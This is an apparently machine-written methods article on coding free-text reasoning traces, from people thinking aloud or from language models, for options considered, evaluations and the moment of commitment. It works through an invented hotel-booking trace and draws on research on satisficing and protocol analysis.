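# Coding free-text reasoning for options considered, evaluations and the moment of commitment

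## What is extracted from a reasoning trace, and where the method comes from

In the social sciences, coding means turning free text into data by labeling parts of it. When the text records someone's reasoning toward a choice, the labels can show which options came up, how the reasoner judged each one, and when the reasoner settled on one. A *reasoning trace* can be a transcript of a person thinking aloud or the text a language model writes before it answers.

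A coder divides the trace into *units*, which may be clauses, sentences or paragraphs, and labels them using a *codebook*, a document of rules, examples and borderline cases. A study of choice needs labels for three things. An *option considered* is an alternative that is examined in the trace, not just named. An *evaluation* is a statement that judges an option against a standard ("too expensive") or against another option ("nearer the station than the first"). The *commitment point* is the unit at which the choice counts as made under a stated rule. The *search sequence* lists the options considered in order, including every return to an earlier option.

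### A trace about a hotel

The following trace is invented. The task is to book a hotel room, and the menu lists six hotels: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir.

- S1. "I need a room under €120 with a rating of at least 8."
- S2. "The Alder is €95 but rated 7.6, so no."
- S3. "The Birch is €140."
- S4. "The Cedar is €110 and rated 8.3, which meets both conditions."
- S5. "I could probably just go with the Cedar."
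- S6. "Let me look at the others too."
- S7. "The Dogwood is €118 and rated 8.4, slightly better but dearer."
- S8. "The Elm might be an option if breakfast matters."
- S9. "The request doesn't mention breakfast."
- S10. "Wait, is the Cedar refundable?"
- S11. "It is, so the Cedar works."
- S12. "I'll book the Cedar."

Some of the coding is easy. The reasoner rejects the Alder on its rating in S2, finds the Cedar satisfactory by the standard of S1 in S4, and judges the Dogwood against the Cedar in S7. S3 gives only a price, but the €120 limit makes the judgement clear. The Elm comes up only in a conditional remark, and the Fir is never mentioned. The commitment point is harder to code. The reasoner leans towards the Cedar in S5, with a "could" and a "probably", and books it in S12, with six sentences in between. How much that gap matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn about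 the choice.

### Satisficing, maximising and the order of search

A long-standing question about a choice is whether the chooser compared every option or stopped at one that was good enough. Herbert Simon described the second procedure in 1955, and economists and psychologists call it *satisficing*. In the lecture *Search and Satisficing*, Dean (2017) explains it with the example of a car lot. The buyer decides what the car must have, looks at the cars one at a time, and buys the first that qualifies. If none qualifies, the buyer goes back for the best of them. A maximiser looks at every car and takes the one with the highest utility. The satisficer walks much less but may miss the same model at a lower price one row further on.

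Satisficing can even be the best policy. Suppose that each look costs k, that the value u of an unseen option comes from a known distribution f, and that the buyer may return to anything already seen. If the best option so far is worth b, another look pays only when it turns up something above b, so its expected gain is the integral of (u − b) f(u) from b upwards. That gain shrinks as b grows. There is therefore one level r at which the gain exactly equals the cost:

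k = ∫ (u − r) f(u) du, integrated from r to infinity.

The buyer should look again if b is below r and stop if b is above it. Dean works backwards from the last option to show that r is the same at every stage. If b is below r, one more look is already worth its cost. If b is above r, the buyer would stop after the next look anyway, and that look is not worth its cost. So r is lower when looking costs more and higher when the options vary more, but it does not depend on the number of options on the lot. This assumes the buyer learns nothing new about f while looking.

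Final choices alone cannot show which of the two procedures a person used. A maximiser who wanted the cheapest room that passed both conditions would compare all six hotels, and could also book the Cedar if the Elm and the Fir turned out to be more expensive or worse. More choices from the same person do not help much. If that person always searches in the same order, satisficing and maximising predict the same choices. An observer can rank the acceptable options first, in search order, and the rest below them by value, and the person will always seem to pick the highest-ranked option available. If the search order can change between choices, satisficing fits any set of choices, because the observer can assume that every option was acceptable and that the person considered the chosen one first.

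They differ in the order of search and the point where it stopped. Caplin, Dean and Martin recorded part of this in *Search and Satisficing*, an experimental paper that shares its title with the lecture. Their participants, New York University students, chose among sums of money written out in words as additions and subtractions, so that finding the value of an option took effort. When provisional choices did not count towards payment, students missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds. In another version, payment depended on the option selected at a random moment, which gave 76 participants a reason to keep their current favourite selected throughout. For nearly 70 percent of them, more than nine in ten switches were to a more valuable option, which is consistent with examining items one after another. Most stopped early if and only if they had found an option above a fixed value.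 That value rose with the number of options, which the theory does not predict.

Caplin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not record options a participant inspected but never selected. For the hotel choice, their data would probably show only the Cedar. The reasoning trace also shows the Alder and the Birch, and why at least one of them was rejected.

Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, draws two predictions from satisficing that search data can contradict. The chosen option should be the last one searched, unless the person has searched them all, and search should become more likely to end as the best option found so far improves. In a rival account, people decide beforehand how many options to look at and keep to that number whatever they find. Dean discusses online book purchases from a panel of 152,000 web users. Some buyers did not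 buy at the last shop they had visited, and the prices they had seen did not affect whether they kept searching. Both findings favour the rival account, though Dean warns that the data have little statistical power and that visiting a page doesn't prove that the buyer understood it. An eye-tracking experiment by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

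The same question now arises for AI shopping agents. *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, gives an example where GPT-5-mini bought the first relevant moisturiser, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash looked at several more and found a better match for $6.54 less. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents on sites designed to steer them, reviewed 200 purchasing runs. In the failed runs, the agent often compared only a few visible options before choosing a product that met the hard requirements. Stopping that early is sensible if the first results are a fair sample of the rest, but it can lead to a poor choice when the seller decides the order. These agents' clicks recorded part of their search. When the comparison happens in text, a coder has to reconstruct the search from the sentences.

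### What moves with the commitment point

If S5 is the commitment point, the search sequence up to that point is Alder, Birch, Cedar. Cedar is the first option to meet the standard set in S1, and it is the one booked, as satisficing predicts. Everything from S6 onwards then counts as checking after the decision.

If we take S12 instead, the search went past a satisfactory option to the Dogwood and perhaps the Elm, then came back to the Cedar. The chosen hotel is no longer the last new option searched, and the exception for an exhausted menu does not apply because the Fir is never considered in the trace. By Dean's first prediction, this is not satisficing. It is not maximising either, since the search left out the Fir. The trace would fit a plan to look at four or five hotels, or a stricter standard than the one in S1, given that refundability comes up as late as S10.

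Both readings use the same trace, but one label is seven sentences away from where it was, so the reasoner counts as a textbook satisficer under one reading but not the other. In a study of several hundred such traces, the share of satisficers would depend heavily on how the coders treated sentences like S5, which is why the definition of the commitment point requires a stated rule.

### From verbal protocols to language models

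The method grew out of an earlier one that failed, in which psychologists such as Titchener asked trained observers to report on events in their own consciousness and took those events as the data. Nobody else could inspect the events, so disagreements about them could not be settled, and by the 1930s behaviourists had stopped studying inner processes. *The Think Aloud Method* (Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) traces the few studies of thinking that continued, from Duncker's work on problem solving and de Groot's on chess players in the 1940s to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 book, which compared transcripts of people thinking aloud with computer models of the same task. These researchers treated the recorded words as the data, which anyone could inspect by reading the transcript. Psychologists call a transcript of this kind a *verbal protocol*.

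Van Someren and colleagues reprint a protocol from Ronald Hamel's study of architects that illustrates what coders find in a reasoning trace. An architect designing a playground proposes a water tap, decides that a tub would be more fun, worries about the mess in winter, and looks for something that gives pleasure in summer and no trouble in the cold months. The finished drawing would not have shown the abandoned ideas. Hamel coded such talk as analysing the problem, proposing a solution, implementing it or evaluating it, and the cycle of these steps was clear in the protocols.

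Many psychologists remained sceptical, and in 1977 Nisbett and Wilson collected many experiments in which people gave wrong accounts of what had influenced them. Ericsson and Simon (1980) responded in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a theory of how people produce verbal reports. People who think aloud verbalise what is in their short-term memory. This changes their thinking only if the instructions require information they would not otherwise attend to. Most of the failures Nisbett and Wilson had collected came from questions that were asked too late or that participants could not answer from memory, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group. Reports given during the task were much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

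Ericsson and Simon wanted verbal reports to be treated as data for a model to explain, like response times and eye movements, and not as a direct view of the mind. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports given during a decision reveal more of the steps leading up to it, while reports given afterwards contain more statements about the final choice. Reports given during the decision are therefore better suited to studying the search sequence.

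Coding was slow from the beginning. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, set out to automate it, partly to save time and partly because fixed rules would be more objective than a human analyst. Their program, PAS-I, handled only cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for digits. It took a transcript cut into segments of one topic each and produced a *problem behaviour graph*, whose nodes are states of the person's knowledge and whose branches are the operations that lead from one state to the next. When the person returned to an earlier state, the program added a new node. A search sequence that keeps returns follows the same principle. *PAS-II* (Waterman and Newell, 1973) describes a second version that was no longer tied to one task, but it was interactive.

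Computers of that period could do little with free speech, so researchers still mostly coded it by hand. By 1982 consumer researchers had the Bettman-Park coding scheme, and Biehal and Chakravarti (1982) reported on its use in *Experiences with the Bettman-Park Verbal-Protocol Coding Scheme*. Van Someren and colleagues saw acceptance of the think-aloud method growing from 1980 on. But Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, write that it has since largely fallen out of favour in cognitive science, though it is still used in education and in research on human-computer interaction. They attribute the decline to the labour involved. A study that takes days to code a handful of people does not suit a field that now expects large samples.

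Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 640 people thinking aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph. Two human coders needed on average 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials. At that pace, the full set of 4,947 trials would have taken 816 hours. The language model finished in under two hours, for $74, but it agreed with the human coders less well than they agreed with each other.

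### A person's report and a model's text

Language models also supply a new kind of trace to code, and its main weakness differs from that of human reports, which leave things out. Ericsson and Simon list the usual gaps: steps that have become automatic, acts of immediate recognition, and thoughts that occur while the task demands full attention. They quote Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If the hotel trace came from a person, the mention of the Dogwood would be good evidence that the person had looked at it. But we could conclude very little from the Fir's absence, since the person may have dismissed it after one glance at a photograph. Speaking may also slow the reasoner down. In the Game of 24, people who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem than people who worked in silence, although the same problems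 were easy or hard in both conditions.

A model's trace is part of the computation that leads to the answer, because the model produces each new piece of text from everything before it, including its own earlier sentences. Even when a researcher cuts the trace short and demands an answer, as in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the model can draw on the internal activations from the preceding text. S4 is therefore available as an input to S12, and changing S4 could change the booking.

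The text does not necessarily show when the answer became fixed. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that, for about half of its multiple-choice questions, a model gave the same answer whenever it was interrupted, from before the first sentence of reasoning to the last. A coder who marks S12 in a model's trace has identified the sentence that announces the booking, but the preference for the Cedar may have formed before S1.

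## Dividing the trace and coding options and evaluations

Coders first divide the trace into units. Two coders cannot compare their labels if they divide it in different places, and if a unit covers two hotels, the coding does not show which one the reasoner looked at first.

### Choosing the unit

Researchers who study speech usually divide it into phrases, because speakers tend to pause between them. According to van Someren and colleagues, people who divide speech while listening to the recording mostly agree on where the phrases end, but the task is harder and less reliable with only a transcript.

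A coder can cut speech into phrases without knowing the task, but must know the researcher's model of how people solve the problem to join these segments into *episodes*. An episode is a run of segments that matches one step in that model. Van Someren and colleagues therefore treat the joining as part of the coding and advise doing it in a separate pass. Joining segments can change the counts a good deal. In one passage, Hamel's architect spends five segments in a row on how children would splash about with the water, which count as five evaluations when coded by segment but only one when coded by episode.

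A program can divide a language model's trace in the same places every time by using full stops and line breaks instead of pauses, which the trace lacks. The usual units are the clause, the sentence, the line and the paragraph.

Dividing the trace into clauses keeps the most detail. S2 of the hotel trace, "The Alder is €95 but rated 7.6, so no", contains a price that passes, a rating that fails and a verdict, and each could have its own label. But "so no" does not name a hotel, and neither does "slightly better" in S7, so the coder has to check the neighbouring text for every such fragment. *Analysis of Meaning Construction* (Langer, 1986), a manual for coding what people said as they thought aloud while reading or writing, uses a somewhat larger unit, a separate remark that expresses one idea. This usually corresponds to a T-unit, which is a main clause with any subordinate clauses attached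 to it. Because people pause so often when they think aloud, Langer left the exact boundaries to the researcher's judgement.

Sentences are easier to find, and they usually name what they are about. A program that cuts at every full stop would split the Alder's rating of 7.6 into 7 and 6, so it needs an exception for decimals. The larger problem is that a sentence can contain several judgements. If the codebook allows only one label per unit, the coder has to leave out either the Alder's price or its rating.

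Dividing a trace by lines takes the least effort, but the line boundaries may have nothing to do with the reasoning. A lecture slide titled *Planning Analysis (Continued)* describes verbal protocols printed at 9 to 11 words a line, with two scorers choosing a planning activity for each line, so the page width determined where each unit ended. Line breaks in a model's trace are better boundaries because the model produces them, but one line may hold a short remark and the next a whole argument.

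In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied how often a reasoning model changes course. They had Qwen3-8B write 6,000 traces on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and treated each non-empty line as a segment. The median trace had 330 segments for the 2024 problems and 405 for the 2025 problems, or very roughly one segment for every 22 words. Each segment received one of four labels (continue, stall, backtrack or exit) and a score for how strongly it backtracked.

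One of their examples shows how dividing the trace by line can raise the number of backtracks. On the first line, the model concludes from a calculation that an equation has no solution. On the second it objects that this contradicts a theorem, on the third it suspects an error in its first steps, and on the fourth it decides where the mistake must be. All four lines count as backtracks, though most readers would probably call this a single change of mind. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi partly solve this by joining backtracks that start within 500 words of each other into a *burst*. Because they measure the gap in words, the model's line breaks have little effect on it, but the number of backtracks inside a burst still depends on line breaks.

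Paragraphs are too coarse for the hotel trace. If S1 to S5 formed one paragraph, three hotels would share a unit and the coder could not put them in order. Larger stretches are more useful for showing the overall course of the reasoning. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way for traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. Its program splits a trace at line breaks and numbers the resulting steps. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then groups the steps into four phases: defining the problem, reaching an initial solution, refining and verifying it, and giving the final answer. Each phase has subphases, such as First Answer, Try Alternative and Abandonment. In a study with 18 participants, people understood the model's reasoning better from this display than from the raw text.

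ReTrace was built for reading traces, and its phases are less suitable for studying search. The instructions require each phase to be a group of consecutive steps. In the hotel trace, the Cedar in S4 would probably be the First Answer, and the Dogwood would then be coded as refinement, although it may have been just the next hotel on the reasoner's list. The phases therefore can't show whether the search ended with the Cedar, because coding the Dogwood as refinement assumes that it did.

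The sentence is the best default unit for coding options and evaluations, provided that one sentence can have several labels. Coders can group the sentences into episodes after coding them.

### What counts as an option considered

A coder could count every hotel the reasoner names as an option considered. This naming rule takes little judgement, but it fails when the reasoner repeats the question. Restating the task is common enough in DeepSeek-R1's traces that Felder and colleagues label it *Rephrase*. If a model began by copying the list of six hotels from the question, the naming rule would count all six as considered, even though the model had not yet looked at any prices.

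Under an examining rule, an option counts when the reasoner gives a fact or a verdict about it that bears on the choice. The Birch counts because S3 gives its price and S1 sets a price limit. The Elm does not, because S8 connects it only with breakfast, and the reasoner notes in S9 that the request doesn't mention breakfast. The Fir doesn't count under either rule. So five options count under the naming rule and four under the examining rule.

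A stricter rule might call for a fact on every requirement. That would also remove the Birch, because the reasoner never gives its rating. The rule would be a bad one for this purpose, since someone who has seen a price of €140 has no reason to look up the rating. Quick rejections like this should still count, and a satisficer's trace should contain plenty of them.

The codebook also has to state what kind of thing counts as an option. In an example from Felder and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 works out that a girl saving for a $100 wallet still needs $5. It then writes the problem as an equation and gets $5 again. The passage is labeled Try Alternative, although only the method changed. One expert who tried an early version of ReTrace asked for a way to tell replication from trying alternatives. In the hotel task, an option is a hotel, so a reasoner who went through the menu by price and then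 by rating would use two methods without adding any options.

Closed menus are easier to code because the coder knows all six names in advance and can easily see that the Fir is missing. When reasoners invent their own options, the coder has no list to check against. After the tap and the tub, Hamel's architect thinks of something that lets out water and can be turned off in winter, then remarks that it drips slowly, and later jokes about a building whose roof comes off. The coder has to decide whether the slow drip is a new option or a detail of the previous one. One workable test is whether a drawing of the first idea would already be a drawing of the second. If so, they are the same option.

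In an open task, the reasoner can also never have seen every option. The exception for an exhausted menu in Dean's first prediction therefore cannot apply, and a maximiser is just someone who searched longer than others would.

Even on a closed menu, one option can go by several names. "The Cedar", "the €110 one" and the "it" in S11 all refer to the same hotel. A list of aliases covers most cases but not relative descriptions. "The cheaper one" would mean the Alder after S3 and the Cedar after S7, so the coder must work out which hotel is meant each time and record its name.

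Reasoners sometimes reject several options together. If S6 had read "The others are all over €120," it would have rejected the Dogwood, the Elm and the Fir at once. All three would count as considered, because the sentence gives a relevant fact about each. But it gives no order, so it is safer to enter the group as a single step with three members than to invent an order by entering three successive steps. A model can also write such a sentence without having checked any of the prices, so it is worth running the analysis with and without the groups. The real S6 only announces a plan to look at the others, so no hotel gets a label for it.

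A return to an earlier option gets a new entry under the same name. Successive units about the same option count as one visit, so S4 and S5 form one visit to the Cedar, and S10 to S12 form another. When the reasoner compares options, the search sequence should include only the option under examination, while the evaluation code records what it was compared with. In S7, for example, the reasoner examines the Dogwood by comparing it with the Cedar, so only the Dogwood enters the sequence. If the Cedar counted as a visit too, every such comparison would look like a return.

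### Coding the evaluations

Each evaluation gets four entries. The attribute is the property being judged, such as price or rating. The direction is whether the judgement is for or against the option. The comparison is whether the reasoner compared the option with a standard or with another option. The outcome is whether the reasoner rejected the option, kept it or preferred it to another, and it stays open if the reasoner never decided.

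Attributes are hard to code when people use their own words for them. Van Someren and colleagues give the example of wine, where trained tasters share a vocabulary but beginners describe the same flavour in whatever terms occur to them. If the differences between people are systematic, the researcher can use part of each person's transcript to build a personal coding scheme. For hotels, a short list of terms for each attribute would usually be enough, with "cheap", "dear" and "€140" all coded as price.

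Outcomes are often missing from the text. The reasoner never explicitly rejects the Birch, so a coder looking for "no" or "too expensive" would leave its outcome open. A sensible rule is to accept an implied judgement when both the standard and the value appear in the text, and to mark it as implied so that the analyst can remove it later. The rule has to cover passes as well as failures. If €140 implies that the Birch failed, then €95 implies that the Alder passed on price, and by the same rule the Dogwood in S7 passed on both price and rating.

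Langer's scheme gives the reason and the verdict different codes. "That's not right" is an evaluation, "Cause its expensive" is evidence, and "I decided not to" is a validation, meaning a sign that the person has carried out a plan or made a decision. S2 would then be evidence followed by a decision, and the analyst would have to combine the two to learn why the Alder was ruled out. The boundaries between codes can be very fine, since the manual codes "I decided not to use it" as a comment on content rather than a validation. Van Someren and colleagues recommend giving typical examples for every code and emphasizing the difference where two codes resemble each other, as these two do.

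In consumer research, Bettman and Park (1980) used protocols in *Effects of Prior Knowledge and Experience and Phase of the Choice Process* to study how consumers' decisions depend on what they already know and how far the choice has progressed. They had set out their scheme for coding the elements of a choice in a working paper the year before, and Biehal and Chakravarti later tried it out. An analyst comparing phases needs to know where in the protocol each evaluation occurs, not just the totals for the whole protocol.

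Telling satisficing from maximising depends mostly on the comparison entry, though position also matters. A satisficer only needs to compare options with a standard, while a maximiser has to compare them with each other at some point, because the best option is by definition at least as good as every other. A trace that compares hotels only with a standard therefore suggests satisficing, and one full of comparisons between hotels suggests maximising.

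Both maximisers and satisficers can depart from this pattern. A maximiser may give each hotel a score and compare the scores only at the end, so most of the trace looks like a series of separate tests. A satisficer who finds nothing acceptable has to compare the options to pick the best one. The buyer in Dean's model of optimal search makes both comparisons throughout, checking each new option against the best so far and the best so far against the threshold r.

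So a comparison with a rival is evidence against satisficing mainly when some option has already met the standard. S7 is such a comparison, because the Cedar had passed in S4. A satisficer using the standard in S1 would have had no reason to weigh the Dogwood against the Cedar, unless they had already decided in S5 and were checking their choice.

Sometimes the standard comes from a rival. After S4, "under €110" and "cheaper than the Cedar" apply to the same hotels. The simplest rule is to always follow the wording, coding the first as a standard and the second as a rival.

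Many of these codes depend on other sentences, which can spoil a test of the search order. In an example from Van Someren and colleagues, "the answer is 15" sounds like a guess if the speaker has been making one error after another, but like a result if the speaker has worked methodically. If coders use the order of the text to assign codes, the codes are not independent evidence about that order. Van Someren and colleagues suggest cutting the protocol into pieces just large enough to code and shuffling them. Crutcher's *A computer-aided digital audio recording and encoding system* describes software that plays recorded segments to the coder in random order.

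Some sentences cannot be coded alone after shuffling. S11 makes no sense without S10, and van Someren and colleagues accept that coders need the context in such cases. For the hotel trace, a compromise would be to show S1 next to every sentence. The coder would then know the standard without knowing the rest of what came before, and could code S3 immediately. S7 would also need a note saying which hotel the Dogwood is "slightly better" than. Coders should not label returns. A program can find them in the list of options, so the coders' ideas about how a search normally goes cannot influence the labels.

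### The hotel trace in codes

The table applies the examining rule and allows implied judgements. A plus marks a judgement in favour of the option, and a minus marks one against it.

| Unit | Option | Attribute and direction | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | none | sets the standard for price and rating | – | – |
| S2 | Alder | price + (implied), rating − | standard | rejected |
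| S3 | Birch | price − (implied) | standard | rejected (implied) |
| S4 | Cedar | price +, rating + | standard | kept |
| S5 | Cedar | none | – | leaning towards it |
| S6 | none | plan to look further | – | – |
| S7 | Dogwood | price +, rating + (both implied) | standard | open |
| | | rating +, price − | Cedar | |
| S8 | Elm, named only | breakfast, conditional | – | – |
| S9 | none | breakfast is not in the request | – | – |
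| S10 | Cedar, return | refundability, as a question | – | – |
| S11 | Cedar | refundability + | new standard | kept |
| S12 | Cedar | none | – | booked |

Of the ten judgements in the table, eight compare an option with a standard and two compare it with a rival. Four of the eight are implied. If the codebook excluded implied judgements, comparisons with a rival would make up a third of the total instead of a fifth, and the same trace would make the reasoner look more like a maximiser. *Please explain your response*, a guide to coding open-text responses, warns of the large number of such "researcher degrees of freedom". Fixing the rule before coding prevents researchers from choosing whichever proportion suits their hypothesis.

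The Dogwood's outcome stays open even though the reasoner books the Cedar. Counting the booking as a rejection of every other hotel would also make the Fir a rejected option, although the trace contains nothing about it.

Refundability first comes up in S10, after the Cedar has passed the original test. The reasoner treats it as a requirement in S11 ("so the Cedar works") but never asks whether the Dogwood is refundable, so the final comparison between the two hotels is uneven. A coder who had recorded only that the Cedar was "good" would have trouble noticing this.

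S1, S6 and S9 contain no evaluation of a hotel, but they should still have codes. Van Someren and colleagues advise separate categories for remarks that the model of the task does not cover, including complaints such as "I hate these kinds of problems". Although that complaint is an evaluation in the everyday sense, a study of hotel choice should code it as a remark about the task and not count it as a rejected option.

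### Set, sequence or graph

Coders can store the options in three forms, each suited to a different range of questions. The simplest is a set, such as {Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood}. A set is enough to count the hotels the reasoner considered and to check whether the chosen one was among them. But it has no order, so it can't show whether the reasoner stopped searching at the Cedar or continued.

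The search sequence (Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Cedar) keeps the order of the options and the return to the Cedar. But a single coding mistake matters more in a sequence than in a total score, where mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. In Langer's manual, agreement between coders on single comments averaged .84, while the reliability of total scores for whole protocols averaged .97. If a coder overlooks the Dogwood, the two visits to the Cedar merge into one, the sequence ends with the first satisfactory hotel, and the reasoner looks like a satisficer.

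A sequence also leaves out what the reasoner knew at each step. The *problem behaviour graph*, which Newell and Simon also used in their 1972 book, records that knowledge in its nodes. The graph starts with the information the task provides and, if the reasoner succeeds, ends with a solution.

Van Someren and colleagues give an example in which a person passes through four states, goes back to the second, and from there moves on to a fifth. Taken literally, this is contradictory, because if a state is everything the person knows, someone who goes back to the second state must have forgotten the third and fourth.

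Their solution is to assume that the person also keeps track of the steps taken so far. A *stack* is one way to model this. Each new state goes on top, and a person who gets stuck returns to a state further down. A stack holds the current path but not the abandoned ones, so a model that used only a stack could return to the same dead end. A *tree* keeps the abandoned paths as well. In the drawing, Waterman and Newell avoid the contradiction by adding a new node for each return.

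For the hotel choice, a simplified graph could look like this:

```
Start: under €120, rating at least 8 (S1)
├── Alder: rating 7.6, rejected (S2)
├── Birch: €140, rejected by implication (S3)
├── Cedar: €110, rating 8.3, kept (S4)
│   └── Cedar again, Dogwood now known:
│       refundable, kept (S10–S11), booked (S12)
└── Dogwood: €118, rating 8.4, open (S7)
```

The branches show which earlier point each step continues from, and the sentence numbers show the order of the steps in time. In a full graph, each node would also contain everything learned before it. By S10, the reasoner knows the Dogwood's price and rating, so the second Cedar node differs from the first even before the question about refunds.

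The plain sequence lists the Cedar twice but doesn't show what happened on the second visit. The reasoner might have learned something new, or might only have checked the price again. The graph separates the two cases because a repeated check adds nothing to the state of knowledge. Felder and colleagues draw a similar distinction between *Correction*, which means fixing an assumption or a calculation, and *Re-examine*, which means going over earlier work without making progress. Yet when DeepSeek-R1 repeats its sums for the wallet and gets $5 again, the passage is labelled *Correction*, even though there was no error to fix.

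The results of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi suggest that the pattern of returns is worth recording. At their moderate thresholds, over nine in ten correct traces and nearly all wrong ones contained at least one backtrack, so the presence of a backtrack hardly separated the two groups, but the arrangement of backtracks did. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces averaged about 4.7 bursts of two or more backtracks, and correct traces fewer than two. Wrong traces also tend to be longer, but the difference remained when the researchers compared traces at the same relative position. In the last twentieth of a trace, a segment was about five times as likely to be a backtrack if the answer was wrong. The labels came from Qwen3-8B itself, with no human codes to check them against. They also do not record which earlier step the model went back to, so nobody could draw a problem behaviour graph from them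 alone.

Drawing a search graph takes more guesswork than listing options. Van Someren and colleagues point out that protocols normally contain the intermediate results of thinking and seldom the operations that produced them. S3 gives a price, for example, but the coder has to infer that the reasoner compared it with the limit. A language model can now write search graphs from transcripts, as in the study of the Game of 24, but it has to infer such steps too. A search sequence with evaluation codes is enough to test whether someone stopped at the first satisfactory option. The graph is worth the extra work when the study is about backtracking itself, for instance whether reasoners go back because they have found a new requirement or because they have run out of options.

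## Locating the moment of commitment

In the hotel trace, the commitment point could be S5, S12 or S11, where the reasoner says that the Cedar "works". A codebook can specify one of four rules for choosing among them.

### Four rules

Under the *first-leaning rule*, the commitment point is the first unit where the reasoner expresses a preference for an option, however weak. In the hotel trace, this is S5, "I could probably just go with the Cedar." S4 does not qualify because the reasoner only notes that the Cedar meets both conditions, without expressing a preference for it.

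Under the *last-stretch rule*, it is the start of the last unbroken stretch in which the reasoner favours the same option. Let F_i be the option favoured at unit i, and F_n the option favoured at the last unit. The commitment point c is the smallest i such that F_j = F_n for all j from i to n:

c = min { i : F_j = F_n for all j = i, …, n }

The coder starts at the end and works backwards until the favoured option changes. Most units express no preference, so the codebook also needs a rule that a favourite stays in place until the reasoner drops it or prefers another option. In the hotel trace there is no favourite from S1 to S4, and the Cedar is the favourite from S5 to S12. S7 and S10 don't interrupt that stretch, because "slightly better but dearer" in S7 leaves the comparison open, and asking in S10 whether the Cedar is refundable doesn't mean giving it up. The commitment point is therefore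 S5 again.

The two rules give the same result here only because the reasoner never changes favourites. If the reasoner had preferred the Dogwood in S7 and returned to the Cedar in S11, the first leaning would still be in S5, but the last stretch would start in S11. A coder who mistook "slightly better" for a preference would cause the same six-sentence shift with one wrong label.

Under the *settlement rule*, the commitment point is the first unit where the reasoner settles on an option without hedging. S5 is hedged, so the commitment point is S11, "It is, so the Cedar works." S11 differs only slightly from S4, which also says that the Cedar passes and contains no hedge. S11 counts because the reasoner already favours the Cedar and has just answered the only open question about it. A codebook should include both sentences as examples, because some coders would otherwise choose S4.

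Finally, the *announcement rule* selects the unit where the reasoner states the choice outright, which is S12. Some traces contain no such sentence. For example, a model could stop reasoning after S11 and mention the booking only in its answer to the user. The codebook therefore has to define whether that answer counts as the announcement or the trace is coded as having none.

The settlement and announcement rules can also pick up a choice that the reasoner later abandons. If the hotel trace had begun with "I'll take the Alder" and the reasoner had noticed the rating afterwards, both rules would put the commitment at that first sentence. Recording these early commitments is useful for studying changes of mind. To date the final choice, the coder should look only for settlements and announcements within the last stretch.

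Researchers have applied versions of the last-stretch rule to language models, using the answers a model would give at each point instead of the preferences it expresses. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines the commitment time as the first position where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and the leading answer does not change afterwards. The paper separates this from the *answer onset*, the first point in the text where a program can read off the answer, and calls the distance between them the *lead*. A rough equivalent in the hotel trace would be the seven sentences from S5 to S12. Adding a margin is sensible because a brief tie between two answers could otherwise break the stretch.

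*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an early correct answer does not count as commitment if any later answer is wrong. By this standard, models doing arithmetic mostly committed near the end of the trace, even though they could sometimes answer correctly before any reasoning. But a model that settles on a wrong answer never commits under this definition, and a choice of hotel may have no correct answer. Comparing each favourite with the final one, as the formula does, works better for choices.

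| Rule | Commitment point | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| First leaning | S5 | How often does the first favourite win? |
| Last stretch | S5 | When did the choice stop changing? |
| Settlement | S11 | When did the reasoner treat the search as finished? |
| Announcement | S12 | When could someone else have acted on the choice? |

The settlement rule is the best of the four for testing satisficing. To run the test, a researcher cuts off the search sequence at the commitment point and checks whether the chosen option came last, as Dean's first prediction requires. Reasoners often begin to favour an option while they are examining it, so the first-leaning and last-stretch rules tend to put the cut straight after the chosen option. Many reasoners would then pass the test however long they went on searching. With the cut at S11, the sequence includes the Dogwood and the return to the Cedar,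 so the trace can fail the test.

### Answer proposals

Language models often reach an answer long before they stop reasoning. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the sentences where this happens, which they call *answer proposals*. An answer proposal must contain an answer, and someone who has read only that far must find it plausible that the model will commit to this answer and end its reasoning within the next couple of sentences.

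A sentence such as "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts as an answer proposal. Guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X" don't count, nor do checks of an existing answer, such as "Let me make sure X is the correct answer". Intermediate results are also excluded. If a problem asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, a sentence that gives only the fraction is not an answer proposal.

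In the hotel trace, S11 and S12 are both answer proposals. Cheng and colleagues count two consecutive sentences separately if both arrive at an answer, since the model could have stopped after the first. S5 is not an answer proposal because it is hedged, although it names a hotel and a booking could easily follow. S4 is again the borderline case.

Cheng and colleagues counted the proposals in traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. They took up to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks and sampled four traces per question. Three of the benchmarks are sets of maths problems, and the other two are multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. The table gives the share of traces with one, two, or at least three distinct proposed answers, with the average number of proposals per trace in brackets.

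| Model | Traces | One answer | Two answers | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 3,202 | 84.4% (8.6) | 11.7% (16.8) | 3.8% (26.6) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3,197 | 89.3% (6.0) | 8.0% (11.3) | 2.7% (23.5) |
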